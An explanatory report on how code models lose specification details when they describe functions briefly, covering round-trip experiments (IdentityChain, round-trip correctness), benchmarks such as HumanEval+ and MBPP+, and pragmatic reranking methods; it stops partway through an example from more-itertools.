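# How Code Models Lose Specification Details by Describing Functions Too Briefly

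## What it means for a code model to drop a detail

A code model is a language model that writes programs from instructions in ordinary language. Most code models can also read a program and describe what it does in a sentence or a paragraph. People use these descriptions as documentation, and a model may later write new code from them. If a description leaves out a filter or a default value, the new code can match the description perfectly and still be wrong.

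Take a function with the following specification, meaning the full statement of what the function must do: "return the smallest positive even number in the list, or −1 if there is none". In Python it could look like this:

```python
def original(numbers):
    found = [n for n in numbers if n > 0 and n % 2 == 0]
    return min(found) if found else -1
```

A model reads this code and writes a description, a natural-language account of the function's behaviour: "returns the smallest even number". Most people would accept that as a summary. Now a model that sees only those five words writes the function again:

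```python
def rewritten(numbers):
    return min(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

This is a perfectly good implementation of the description. Three tests show how far it is from the original.

| Input | Original returns | Rewritten code returns | Lost detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 2, 7] | 2 | 2 | none visible |
| [−4, 6] | 6 | −4 | the filter "positive" |
| [3, 5] | −1 | an error | the boundary case "or −1 if there is none" |

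The rebuilt code passes the first of three tests and fails the other two. If the first test were the only one, the loss would go unnoticed. Describing code, rebuilding it from the description alone, and comparing how the two programs behave is called a round trip. Its fidelity is the share of the original's tests that the rebuilt code passes, which here is one third.

The example is invented, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding et al., 2024) contains a very similar real case, in which the code returns −1 when it finds no even number and the model's summary omits the −1.

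### Models, benchmarks and scores

A foundation model has learned only to continue text and code, so researchers give it the beginning of a document to complete. This is typically the function's first line followed by a docstring, the short explanatory text that Python programmers put at the top of a function. An instruction-tuned model is a foundation model trained further to follow requests, so researchers can give it a request such as "summarise this function".

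Because the docstring comes before the code, a model that continues text naturally goes from description to program, not the reverse. This made it hard for Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) to get Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to write docstrings for existing code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they describe training a separate version, Codex-D, on examples with the docstring moved to the end.

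The same paper introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many public problems already sit. Each problem has a docstring, a reference solution and a handful of unit tests, small automatic checks that run the function on one input and compare the result with the right answer. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model's first program solves. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs solves the problem. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues sampled n programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed every test, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

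$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For k = 1 this is c/n. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still uses a variant that needs less compute, taking a single program per problem with the randomness switched off. Either way, a program has to pass every test to count. The rewritten function above has a fidelity of one third but would contribute nothing to pass@1, so fidelity and pass@1 measure different things and can't be compared directly.

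*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other standard benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems. Each problem has a statement, usually one sentence long, and three tests; the reference solutions average 6.8 lines. The paper includes the tests in the prompt, so a test can supply a detail missing from the sentence. For example, a model that sees "[3, 5] should give −1" doesn't need that result described in words.

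Strong models now solve nearly every problem in both benchmarks. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with one attempt per problem, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of the 164 HumanEval problems and 11 of 378 from MBPP. This makes the benchmarks poor tests of coding skill but arguably better for studying descriptions, since a strong model that fails to rebuild one of these functions probably didn't fail for lack of skill. Their weakness is that a function of six or seven lines has few details to lose.

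### Where the detail goes missing

Sometimes the specification is complete but the code doesn't implement all of it, so a fuller description wouldn't help. One HumanEval problem requires a function that checks a string of square brackets for a valid subsequence with at least one nested pair. All six models that Sharifloo and colleagues tested instead checked whether the brackets balance, a much more familiar problem. Codex made cruder errors. One docstring called for adding 3 to y, subtracting 4 from both x and w, and returning the product of all four numbers, but the code didn't subtract anything from w and multiplied only two of the numbers. Chen and colleagues also built artificial docstrings by chaining simple string operations, and each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

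In the worked example, the detail is lost one step earlier, when the code is turned into a description. Chen and colleagues had no automatic way to score Codex-D's docstrings, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand, ten for each problem, and accepted a docstring only if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body". About 20% qualified. Among the most common failures was a missing detail, such as the requirement that an answer have two decimal places. Codex-D dates from 2021, so the percentage has little bearing on current models, but the grading standard is still good. The word "uniquely" rules out "returns the smallest even number", which fits other functions just as well. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale, where over-compressed descriptions of large files left out internals that a model needed to rebuild the files.

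A model can also lose a detail while it is working on a task, without anybody requesting a description. Before writing code it may restate the task as a plan or a to-do list, or it may summarise a long conversation so as to carry on from the summary. Suppose the plan reads "find the smallest even number". If the user's original wording is still in front of the model, the model can recover the rest from there. If only the plan survives, the model is in the position of the one that saw five words. (It can also write a complete plan and then fail to follow it, which is the bracket problem again.)

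Finally, the tests can omit the detail, which hides an earlier loss but doesn't cause a new one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution to a HumanEval problem that requires the sorted common elements of two lists. The code passed every HumanEval test even though it sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which discards the order.

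Their remedy was HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 problems and raises the average number of tests from 9.6 to 764. ChatGPT first wrote around 30 inputs per problem. A program then repeatedly altered these inputs, for example by adding or subtracting one from a number or deleting an item from a list, and compared the model's code with a corrected reference solution on each new input. In the example above, deleting the 4 and the 2 from [4, 2, 7] leaves [7], which exposes the missing −1. Subtracting one from the 2 twice gives [4, 0, 7], for which the original returns 4 and the rewritten code returns 0.

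On the larger test set, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests moved ahead of it. Using too few tests can therefore inflate scores and distort comparisons between models, including those between a foundation model and its instruction-tuned version. MBPP also has an extended version, MBPP+, with 35 times as many tests. The EvalPlus project, which maintains both extended benchmarks, removed broken problems from MBPP+, leaving 378.

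Humans also drop edge cases, which are inputs at the limit of what a function handles, such as an empty list. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, five of which failed on edge cases.

### Omission, misdescription and vague specifications

An omission is a behaviour that the code or specification has and the description does not mention. A misdescription is a behaviour that the description states wrongly, such as "returns the smallest positive even number, or 0 if there is none". The two can overlap. For example, "returns the smallest even number" omits the filter, but it is also false of the original function whenever the list contains a negative even number. A workable rule is to call the error an omission if adding words would fix it, and a misdescription if the existing words have to change.

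Distinguishing omission from invention helps identify the cause, since a preference for short text could explain why a model leaves something out but hardly why it makes something up. Chen and colleagues list both as common failures of Codex-D. Besides leaving out details, the model sometimes relied too much on the function's name and invented a problem unrelated to the code. They do not count the two failures separately, so their 20% figure does not measure how often the model omitted details.

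Sometimes the specification never settled the detail. If the original request had been only "return the smallest even number", there would be no right answer for [3, 5], and a model that raised an error would not have dropped a detail. Benchmarks contain many such specifications. Austin and colleagues quote an MBPP problem that requires a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", without specifying which squares. They checked and edited 426 of the problems by hand, fixing unclear wording, odd function signatures and tests that didn't match the text. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. Not all of that gain comes from clearer wording, but it gives some idea of how many apparent model failures can start in the problem statement. Liu and colleagues found similar gaps in HumanEval, where a docstring may not specify which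 inputs are legal, and added explicit input conditions to 83 of the 164 problems.

BigCodeBench-Hard, a harder benchmark, has prompts that leave details unspecified and tests that accept only one choice. Sharifloo and colleagues report that models failed some of its tasks because they guessed the wrong column names for an output file. Another task, which required a loop over every address in a network, is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped the two addresses that programmers conventionally reserve and failed, while Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model on the other three benchmarks, looped over all of them and passed. Sharifloo and colleagues treat the stronger model's choice as reasonable in general. It probably is, but the prompt covered all the addresses, so Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have departed from the specification rather than filled a gap in it.

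Studies that start from working code mostly avoid the problem, because a program does something definite on every input, including inputs its author never thought about. The problem remains in studies that start from a human-written docstring, wherever the docstring doesn't specify what the function should do.

### Brevity bias and instructions to be brief

In this report, "brevity bias" means a code model's tendency to produce or prefer shorter text even when that text loses details someone will need later. Two papers use the phrase for related problems. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a model's instructions and drift towards short, generic ones. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to search systems that score a short text above a longer one containing the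 same evidence.

An instruction to be brief is a separate cause, and it can do damage even in a model that doesn't tend to be brief. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes one case. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the limit four days after introducing it. Anthropic did not trace the drop to omitted details in particular.

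Instruction-tuned models may not lean towards brevity in the first place. Borisov, Gröger and Mikhael (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 assistant models on prompts where a short answer is best, including coding requests that a single line would satisfy, and measured how much longer the answers were than necessary. Many models padded one-line answers with explanation and formatting. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that training on people's preferences can reward longer answers. These results don't show whether models include every detail when they describe code, because a model can write three paragraphs about a function without mentioning the −1.

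To separate the two causes, an experiment has to vary either the instruction or the model's training while keeping the other fixed. Many natural set-ups don't do this. A prompt for a "one-sentence summary" limits length, and so, less obviously, does a prompt whose only example is a short docstring. Training data may have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues suspected that the docstrings in their training data were poor because developers spend less time on them, and Codex-D produced docstrings such as "I just found this function online". The model may also have failed to process the −1 branch in the code. If the omission persists when the prompt requests every behaviour and sets no length limit, a bias toward short text is probably the wrong explanation.

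## Why a short description fits more than one program

Suppose a function's behavior is defined by five independent yes-or-no choices. These can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, each giving a different program. A description that specifies three of the choices still fits 2² = 4 programs, and each further choice it leaves open doubles that number.

The worked example has this structure. A function like it could return the smallest number or the largest, return the number itself or its position in the list, consider only even numbers or all of them, consider only positive numbers or all of them, and return −1 or raise an error when nothing qualifies. "Returns the smallest even number" leaves open the positive filter and the −1. Four programs therefore fit it, and all four return 2 for [4, 2, 7]:

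| Positive numbers only? | If nothing qualifies | Result for [−4, 6] | Result for [3, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (the original) | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| yes | error | 6 | error |
| no | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| no (the rewritten code) | error | −4 | error |

This count assumes that the reader expects a summary to omit details, and so doesn't take the sentence to rule out a positive filter. The count is often higher for real functions, because omitting a default value that could be −1, 0, None or an empty list more than doubles the number of programs that fit the description.

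A reader who picked one of the four programs at random would find the original a quarter of the time. A language model instead tends to fill in the missing details with whatever is most usual. Here that is probably the program in the last row, because it needs no extra filter and Python's built-in `min` already raises an error on an empty list. So a model can do worse than chance on the details that make a function unusual.

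In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) measure this kind of gap by dividing the number of facts an instruction correctly conveys by the number it conveys or should have conveyed. A description that gives three of five conditions and nothing false scores 3/5. They predict that false or irrelevant instructions lead to moves that fail, while omissions lead to moves that are legal but wrong. The −4 in the table is the code equivalent of a legal but wrong move.

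The experiments use a block-building game in which three "director" models instruct a "builder" model. Even when every model could see the whole target, teams of GPT-4.1-mini added only 10 percentage points of the structure in 20 turns, while a builder working alone added 62. This gap overstates how much communicating reduces progress, because the lone builder also received three legal moves based on the real target at each step.

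### A speaker who pays by the word

Rational Speech Acts, a mathematical model of conversation, gives one possible explanation for why a writer would choose a description that leaves four programs open. The model builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume speakers are being cooperative. In the version that Goodman and Frank (2016) review in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a speaker wants to be understood but also to save effort, and a listener works out the meaning by considering what such a speaker would have said.

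The model starts from a literal listener, who hears an utterance u and only rules out the meanings s that would make it false:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

P(s) is how likely the meaning was beforehand, and the double brackets equal 1 if u is true of s and 0 otherwise. The speaker has a meaning in mind and chooses among utterances with probability

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

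The logarithm measures how well the utterance identifies the meaning for a literal listener, C(u) is the utterance's cost, and α controls how strictly the speaker sticks to the best option. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate this with a speaker who must use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. A listener who takes words literally would always choose the blue circle on hearing "circle", and would choose it half of the time on hearing "blue". If all words take equal effort and the speaker's rationality parameter α is 1, a speaker who means the blue circle therefore says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square,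 "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says each half of the time. If the blue square and the blue circle were equally likely to begin with, a listener who hears "blue" should give the square a 60% probability, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The listener should choose the circle instead if it was more than 1.5 times as likely as the square to begin with.

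Leaving a detail out of a description of code can give readers a false belief. A cooperative writer would probably mention that a function keeps only positive numbers, so a reader who sees no mention of a filter has some reason to conclude that there isn't one.

The cost term weakens that inference and shows how leaving things out could be rational. Suppose the cost is C(u) = λ × the number of words, as in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020). The speaker has the original function in mind and can choose from three descriptions. The literal listener considers all the programs that fit a description equally likely, and α = 1. The last three columns give the probability that the speaker chooses each description at three values of λ.

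| Description | Words | Programs that fit | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns the smallest positive even number, or −1 if there is none | 12 | 1 | 41% | 16% | 1% |
| returns the smallest positive even number | 6 | 2 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| returns the smallest even number | 5 | 4 | 21% | 34% | 52% |

At λ = 0.3, for instance, the twelve-word description has a weight of 1 × e^−3.6 = 0.027, the six-word description 0.5 × e^−1.8 = 0.083, and the five-word description 0.25 × e^−1.5 = 0.056. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the percentages.

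As the penalty per word, λ, rises, the speaker prefers vaguer descriptions and drops the −1 first. The −1 clause and the word "positive" are equally informative, since each halves the number of programs that fit, but the clause takes six words and "positive" takes one. The clause is therefore worth including only until λ reaches about 0.12, while "positive" is worth including up to about 0.69. A speaker of this kind would tend to drop boundary cases before filters because a boundary case usually needs its own clause.

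This shows how a speaker could rationally omit details, but not that language models compute anything similar. The penalty per word is a free parameter, and some value will fit almost any description, so the mere fact that models omit details is very weak evidence for the theory.

More direct tests are also discouraging. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores for phrases that pick out an object with the scores from Rational Speech Acts. It found some positive correlation, but not enough to conclude that Llama behaves like a pragmatic speaker. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. Reweighting Qwen3 32B's candidate clues by how well a simulated listener would recover the number reduced human guessers' average error from 15.5 to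 11.9. If the model's ordinary clues already came from this calculation, doing it explicitly would probably have helped less. The experiment didn't penalize longer clues, so it doesn't test brevity.

It isn't clear that the theory describes human speakers either. Goodman and Frank note that people often say more than they need to, and that most research on the model is about listeners.

### Choosing among candidate programs

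When a model reads an instruction, several programs may seem to fit. One common remedy is reranking, which means sampling candidate programs and choosing the one with the best score. The simplest score, which Chen and colleagues used for Codex, is P(code | instruction), the probability the model assigns to the program given the instruction.

This score tends to be higher for short programs. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which is at most 1, so adding a token can't raise it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, found that many of the short programs with high scores are trivial, containing only a return statement. Dividing the log-probability by the program's length overcorrects and gives high scores to long, repetitive code. In one test with Codex, accuracy fell as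 the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad program with a high score.

When a system ranks finished outputs by their total probability, the scoring rule alone can favor short ones, even without instruction tuning. This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary summaries, where a model samples a single description word by word.

Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the score by a "reviewer" term, P(instruction | code). They get it from the same model by reversing the prompt: the program comes first, then a request for a docstring, and the model scores the original instruction as the answer. Writing c for the code and I for the instruction, Bayes' rule shows why this should help:

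$$\log P(c \mid I) + \log P(I \mid c) = 2\log P(c \mid I) - \log P(c) + \text{constant}$$

The combined score penalises programs that are likely under any instruction. (The equation is exact only if both prompts reflect a single consistent probability distribution, which they do only roughly at best.) Coder-Reviewer reranking beat the best version of the simple score in 43 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 17 percentage points. However, when the researchers planted programs containing only a comment that repeated the instruction, the reviewer term tended to rank them highly.

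Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, go further and compare candidates with each other. Their method, CodeRSA, samples ten programs and has the model write a short description of what each one does. It then computes the probability of every program under the original instruction I₀ and under each of the ten descriptions. For two programs cᵢ and cⱼ with descriptions Iᵢ and Iⱼ, the comparison is

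$$\Delta_{ij} = [\log P(c_i \mid I_0) - \log P(c_i \mid I_j)] - [\log P(c_j \mid I_0) - \log P(c_j \mid I_i)]$$

Each bracket measures how much better a program fits the original instruction than it fits its rival's description, and cᵢ wins if Δ is positive. A generic program tends to do badly because it also fits its rivals' descriptions fairly well. The final score combines a program's share of wins with its average log-probability across all eleven texts, after rescaling both.

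For example, the instruction for MBPP+ task 784 requires "the product of first even and odd number of a given list". One of Llama-3-8B's candidates takes two inputs, named `even` and `odd`, and multiplies them, leaving out the list and the need to find the first even and odd numbers in it. Another candidate follows the instruction. The reviewer row below is the combined score minus the P(code | instruction) score.

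| | Generic program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| log P(code \| instruction) | −23.06 | −36.67 |
| log P(instruction \| code) | −46.87 | −36.18 |
| Coder-Reviewer total | −69.93 | −72.85 |
| Pairwise wins | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The simple score is 13.61 higher for the generic program than for the correct one, which makes the generic program roughly 800,000 times as probable. The reviewer term is 10.69 higher for the correct program, which isn't enough to reverse the order, but CodeRSA picks the correct program.

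Here the model had the full instruction, so it lost the details while writing the code, not in a description. But it described the generic program as "Return the product of two numbers, one even and one odd", which could easily pass as a short summary of the correct program too. A reader given only that sentence would reasonably write the generic program.

Cao and colleagues tested four open-weight models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, and averaged the results over five separately sampled pools of candidates. CodeRSA had the best average in 10 of the 12 settings. In the other two, both with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a method that favours programs whose wording resembles that of the other candidates did best. CodeRSA beat both the simple score and Coder-Reviewer in all 12 settings. With Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval+, it reached 59.9%, against 52.0% for Coder-Reviewer and 49.9% for the simple score.

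Some of these gains are less solid than the count suggests. CodeRSA's advantage over Coder-Reviewer was statistically significant in all five pools in only two settings, and in three settings it wasn't significant in any pool. With Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+, the pairwise comparison alone scored 40.1%, about the same as the simple score's 40.2%, while combining it with the average reached 47.8%. A closer copy of Rational Speech Acts, which compares all the descriptions at once, did worse than CodeRSA in all four settings tested. I think these results are evidence that contrasting candidates is a useful trick, but not strong evidence for the underlying theory.

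CodeRSA can't show whether a penalty per word causes omissions either, since it leaves that penalty out. It also can't find a correct program that isn't among the candidates. It depends on model-written descriptions, which were mostly accurate in a hand check of 400 but sometimes missed a detail. It is also slow, taking 3.16 seconds per problem to rerank in one test, compared with 0.42 for Coder-Reviewer.

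### When writer and reader share their defaults

Details missing from the description, counted as lost so far, may be recoverable when the same model writes the description and later writes code from it, because the writer and the reader then have the same defaults. Suppose the original function raises an error on an empty list, and the model would write code that does so anyway. The description can omit this without changing the resulting code. In the speaker formula, the literal listener's P(s) already gives more weight to the right program, so extra words add little. At λ = 0.1, the five-word description scores higher than the twelve-word one once the reader would recover the right program from it about half of the time.

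Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and measured how often models met a requirement that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. When prompts stated more requirements, accuracy on those requirements dropped by up to 19%. A prompt optimiser that chose which requirements to state improved accuracy while shortening the prompts by 43%. Leaving out requirements that the model would meet anyway can therefore improve a prompt.

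The argument fails when the original program differs from the default. Yang and colleagues found that models guessed 70.7% of formatting requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations and so resemble filters and edge cases. Their tasks produced prose and their models are now old, so the percentages probably don't transfer to current code models. I expect the ordering to hold up better, because unusual conditions are hard to guess. In the worked example, a model that raises an error by default will miss the −1, even if it can predict its own defaults accurately.

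A short description that is good enough for one model may also fail with another, even a newer version of the same model. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Different models still seem to have a fair amount in common. When Cao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B describe and score Qwen2.5-7B's programs, and the reverse, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. But their method, CodeRSA, includes the original instruction throughout, so this is a weak test of whether one model can recover what another left out.

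Even when the same model writes and reads the description, it can see the code, including the −1, only as the writer. To omit details safely, the writer has to predict what it would write without the code, and having the same defaults as the reader doesn't guarantee that it can. A round trip with one model in both roles tests this directly, but a high score doesn't show that the description would work for a different model or for a human.

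## Round-trip experiments on single functions

IdentityChain, the method that Min and colleagues built for *Beyond Accuracy*, gives one model both roles and makes it alternate between them. The chain starts from a benchmark's specification s₀, from which the model writes a program p₀. The model then sees only p₀ and writes a docstring s₁ for it, and from s₁ alone it writes a second program p₁. Each further round repeats the last two steps, and the main experiments run for five rounds:

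$$s_0 \to p_0 \to s_1 \to p_1 \to \cdots \to s_5 \to p_5$$

After the first program, every function is named `func`. Benchmark functions have meaningful names, and a name like `smallest_positive_even` would let the model restore a filter missing from the docstring. A meaningful name would also contradict the code whenever p₀ was wrong.

In the worked example, p₀ is the original function, s₁ could be "returns the smallest even number", and p₁ is the rewritten function. The next docstring describes p₁, which has no filter and no −1, so it would probably be identical to s₁, and p₂ would be the same as p₁. The details disappear in the first round, and later rounds can restore them only by chance.

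Min and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input always gives the same output. Once a docstring or program repeats, the rest of the chain repeats too, and the experiment can stop early. Most of the breaks they found came within the first three rounds.

### Scoring a chain

To compare two successive programs, Min and colleagues run both on the benchmark's tests and compute the Test Output Match score:

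$$\mathrm{TOM}(p_i, p_{i+1}) = \frac{\text{number of tests on which both programs give the same output}}{\text{number of tests}}$$

Test Output Match is one third on the three tests of the worked example, the same as the fidelity. The two measures can differ when the first program is wrong, because fidelity requires correct answers and Test Output Match only requires both programs to give the same answers. For example, if both p₀ and p₁ wrongly return 0 for [3, 5], that test counts as a match.

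When both programs crash, their full error messages have to agree, so a rebuilt function that raises the right kind of error with different wording counts as a mismatch.

Self-consistency over n rounds, SCₙ, is the share of specifications for which every successive pair of programs, from p₀ to pₙ, matches on every test. A chain with a Test Output Match of 0.95 in one round therefore does not count as self-consistent. Strong self-consistency, SSCₙ, adds the condition that p₀ passes all its tests. So SSC₅ is the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt and still solves after each of five rounds of describing and rewriting the program.

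### How many chains broke

The experiments used 163 problems from a reduced version of HumanEvalPlus, with 16.5 tests per problem on average, and 257 hand-checked MBPP problems with three tests each. The abstract counts eleven models, though the results list thirteen, including foundation and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. All of them date from before 2025, so the scores are history and say little about current models. These are the results for the four commercial models on HumanEvalPlus, in percent:

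| Model | pass@1 | SSC₅ | SC₁ | SC₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0 | 59.5 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 84.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 40.5 | 56.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 54.6 | 20.2 | 44.2 | 27.6 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were only three points apart on pass@1 but 23 points apart on SSC₅. GPT-4-Turbo solved more problems than GPT-4 and then lost more of them. The losses were smaller on MBPP, where GPT-4 went from 72.8% to 62.6% and GPT-3.5 from 68.9% to 54.9%. They may be smaller because MBPP's functions are simpler, or because its three tests miss more differences than sixteen would.

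GPT-4's SC₅ is higher than its pass@1, which is possible because a chain can preserve a wrong program. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that GPT-4's first program was correct for 122 problems, and that 104 of those programs (85%) survived five rounds. Of its 41 wrong programs, 20 (49%) survived. For GPT-3.5, 66 of 117 correct programs (56%) and 16 of 46 wrong ones (35%) survived.

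Wrong programs were harder to preserve, possibly because the model fills gaps in a description with its usual defaults. A correct solution to a beginner's exercise tends to be the usual program, while a wrong one tends to be peculiar. But the problems a model gets wrong are also harder on average, and harder code is more difficult to describe and rewrite regardless of defaults. The counts can't separate these explanations.

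### What was wrong with the descriptions

A broken chain shows that the behaviour changed somewhere between two programs. To see whether the docstring caused the change, Min and colleagues had people judge, for each problem in one round of GPT-3.5's chains, whether the docstring s₁ meant the same as the program p₀. They then correlated these judgements with the Test Output Match score.

Test Output Match had a correlation of 0.461. Simpler comparisons of the two programs had lower correlations, with 0.294 for checking only whether both pass or both fail and 0.179 for CodeBLEU, a measure of textual and structural similarity between programs. On the 117 problems whose first program was correct, Test Output Match reached 0.500, compared with 0.381 for the best measure that compares the docstring's text with the original specification.

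So Test Output Match was the best automatic measure tested, but still only a moderate guide to whether a description is right. It can disagree with a human judgment for several reasons. The model may restore an omitted detail by default, so the programs match even though the description is incomplete. The model may also misread a complete description. Finally, under the human standard, a docstring with a correct explanation but a wrong input-output example counted as wrong, even though a model could easily rebuild the function from it.

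The paper prints some of the faulty docstrings. In the case already mentioned, the −1 comes from an implicit "else" branch, a final return statement that runs when no earlier condition applied. Two summaries describe the explicit conditions but omit that return statement. Another docstring omits a check that a value is an integer. Min and colleagues take these omissions as signs that models generally have a poor grasp of implicit logic and data types. They also report that models often wrote a correct explanation followed by examples with the wrong outputs.

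The paper gives no count of any of these, so readers can't tell from it whether omissions caused most of the broken chains or only a few memorable ones.

On MBPP, the prompt may also have encouraged short docstrings, since its only example was one of the benchmark's one-sentence problems.

### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, start from existing code instead of a specification. A model describes a piece of code x, producing a description y. The researchers delete the code, put the description in its place as a TODO comment, and have the same model write code x̂ to replace it. The round-trip correctness of x is the expected similarity between the rebuilt code and the original:

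$$\mathrm{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]$$

M is the model with a prompt for describing code, and M⁻¹ is the same model with a prompt for writing it. In the main experiments, sim is 1 if the rebuilt code passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues estimated the expectation from three descriptions of each piece of code, rebuilding the code once from each, so each piece can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

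A model can sometimes rebuild the code without any description, because the function's name and the surrounding lines give it away. To correct for this, they measure the "lift", the improvement over an uninformative comment ε, which here is "TODO: Implement.":

$$L(x) = \mathrm{RTC}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\varepsilon)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]$$

A lift of zero means the description didn't help, either because it was poor or because the code was obvious without it. A negative lift means the description made the results worse.

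For HumanEval, the researchers removed each docstring and had the model describe the reference solution. All values in the table below are percentages. The last column is how often the model rebuilt the function from the uninformative comment, calculated as round-trip correctness minus lift.

| Model | pass@1 | Round-trip correctness | Lift | Without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | 75.6 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 9.8 |
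| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 19.6 | 15.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 | 15.2 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 | 8.5 |

Every model did much worse when working from its own descriptions than from the original docstrings. DeepSeek-Coder solved 75.6% of the problems with the original docstrings and 40.2% with its own descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues attribute the drop to the input-output examples in the original docstrings, which the prompt for descriptions didn't request, and to errors the models introduce when they write descriptions.

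The length limit is a third possible explanation. The experiment limited descriptions to 128 characters so that models would have to "compress" their understanding into a short sentence and verbose models would gain no advantage. That is a sensible way to compare models, but a model that left out a boundary case may have had no room for it.

How much the limit mattered would have depended on the function. "Returns the smallest positive even number, or −1 if there is none" takes 65 characters and fits easily, while a function with four or five branches may not fit at all. The researchers tried no other limit, so the study can't show how much of the loss the cap caused. (Two of the three descriptions in the example they print are somewhat longer than 128 characters, so either they didn't apply the limit strictly or they edited the example.)

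### Code from real projects

Because round-trip correctness needs only code and tests, Allamanis and colleagues could also apply it to ordinary software. They collected 77 open-source Python projects with working test suites and sampled short stretches of code, between 32 and 384 characters long. They kept a stretch only if deleting it changed the test results, which ruled out about 40% of the candidates. After dropping projects with too few usable stretches, they had 5,961 samples from 58 projects.

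Scores varied widely between projects. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini Nano 2 did very well on a collection of textbook algorithms and worst on jedi, a library that analyses Python code. The average lift was 21.5% for Gemini Pro and 7.0% for Nano 2. Both were higher than on HumanEval, probably because HumanEval's function names already reveal much of what the functions do.

One printed example of an omission involves a function from the library more-itertools that goes through a sequence and returns items that haven't appeared recently. The function stores the last n items in a deque, a list that holds at most n items and drops the oldest to make room for a new one. The deleted code runs only when the deque is full. It looks up the oldest item and lowers that item's count by one, or removes the count if it was 1.

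Gemini Pro described this code three times:

- The first description explains how the count changes but misses the outer "if", the condition that the window must be full. The rebuilt code removes the oldest item on every pass, and so fails on the very first one, when the window is still empty.
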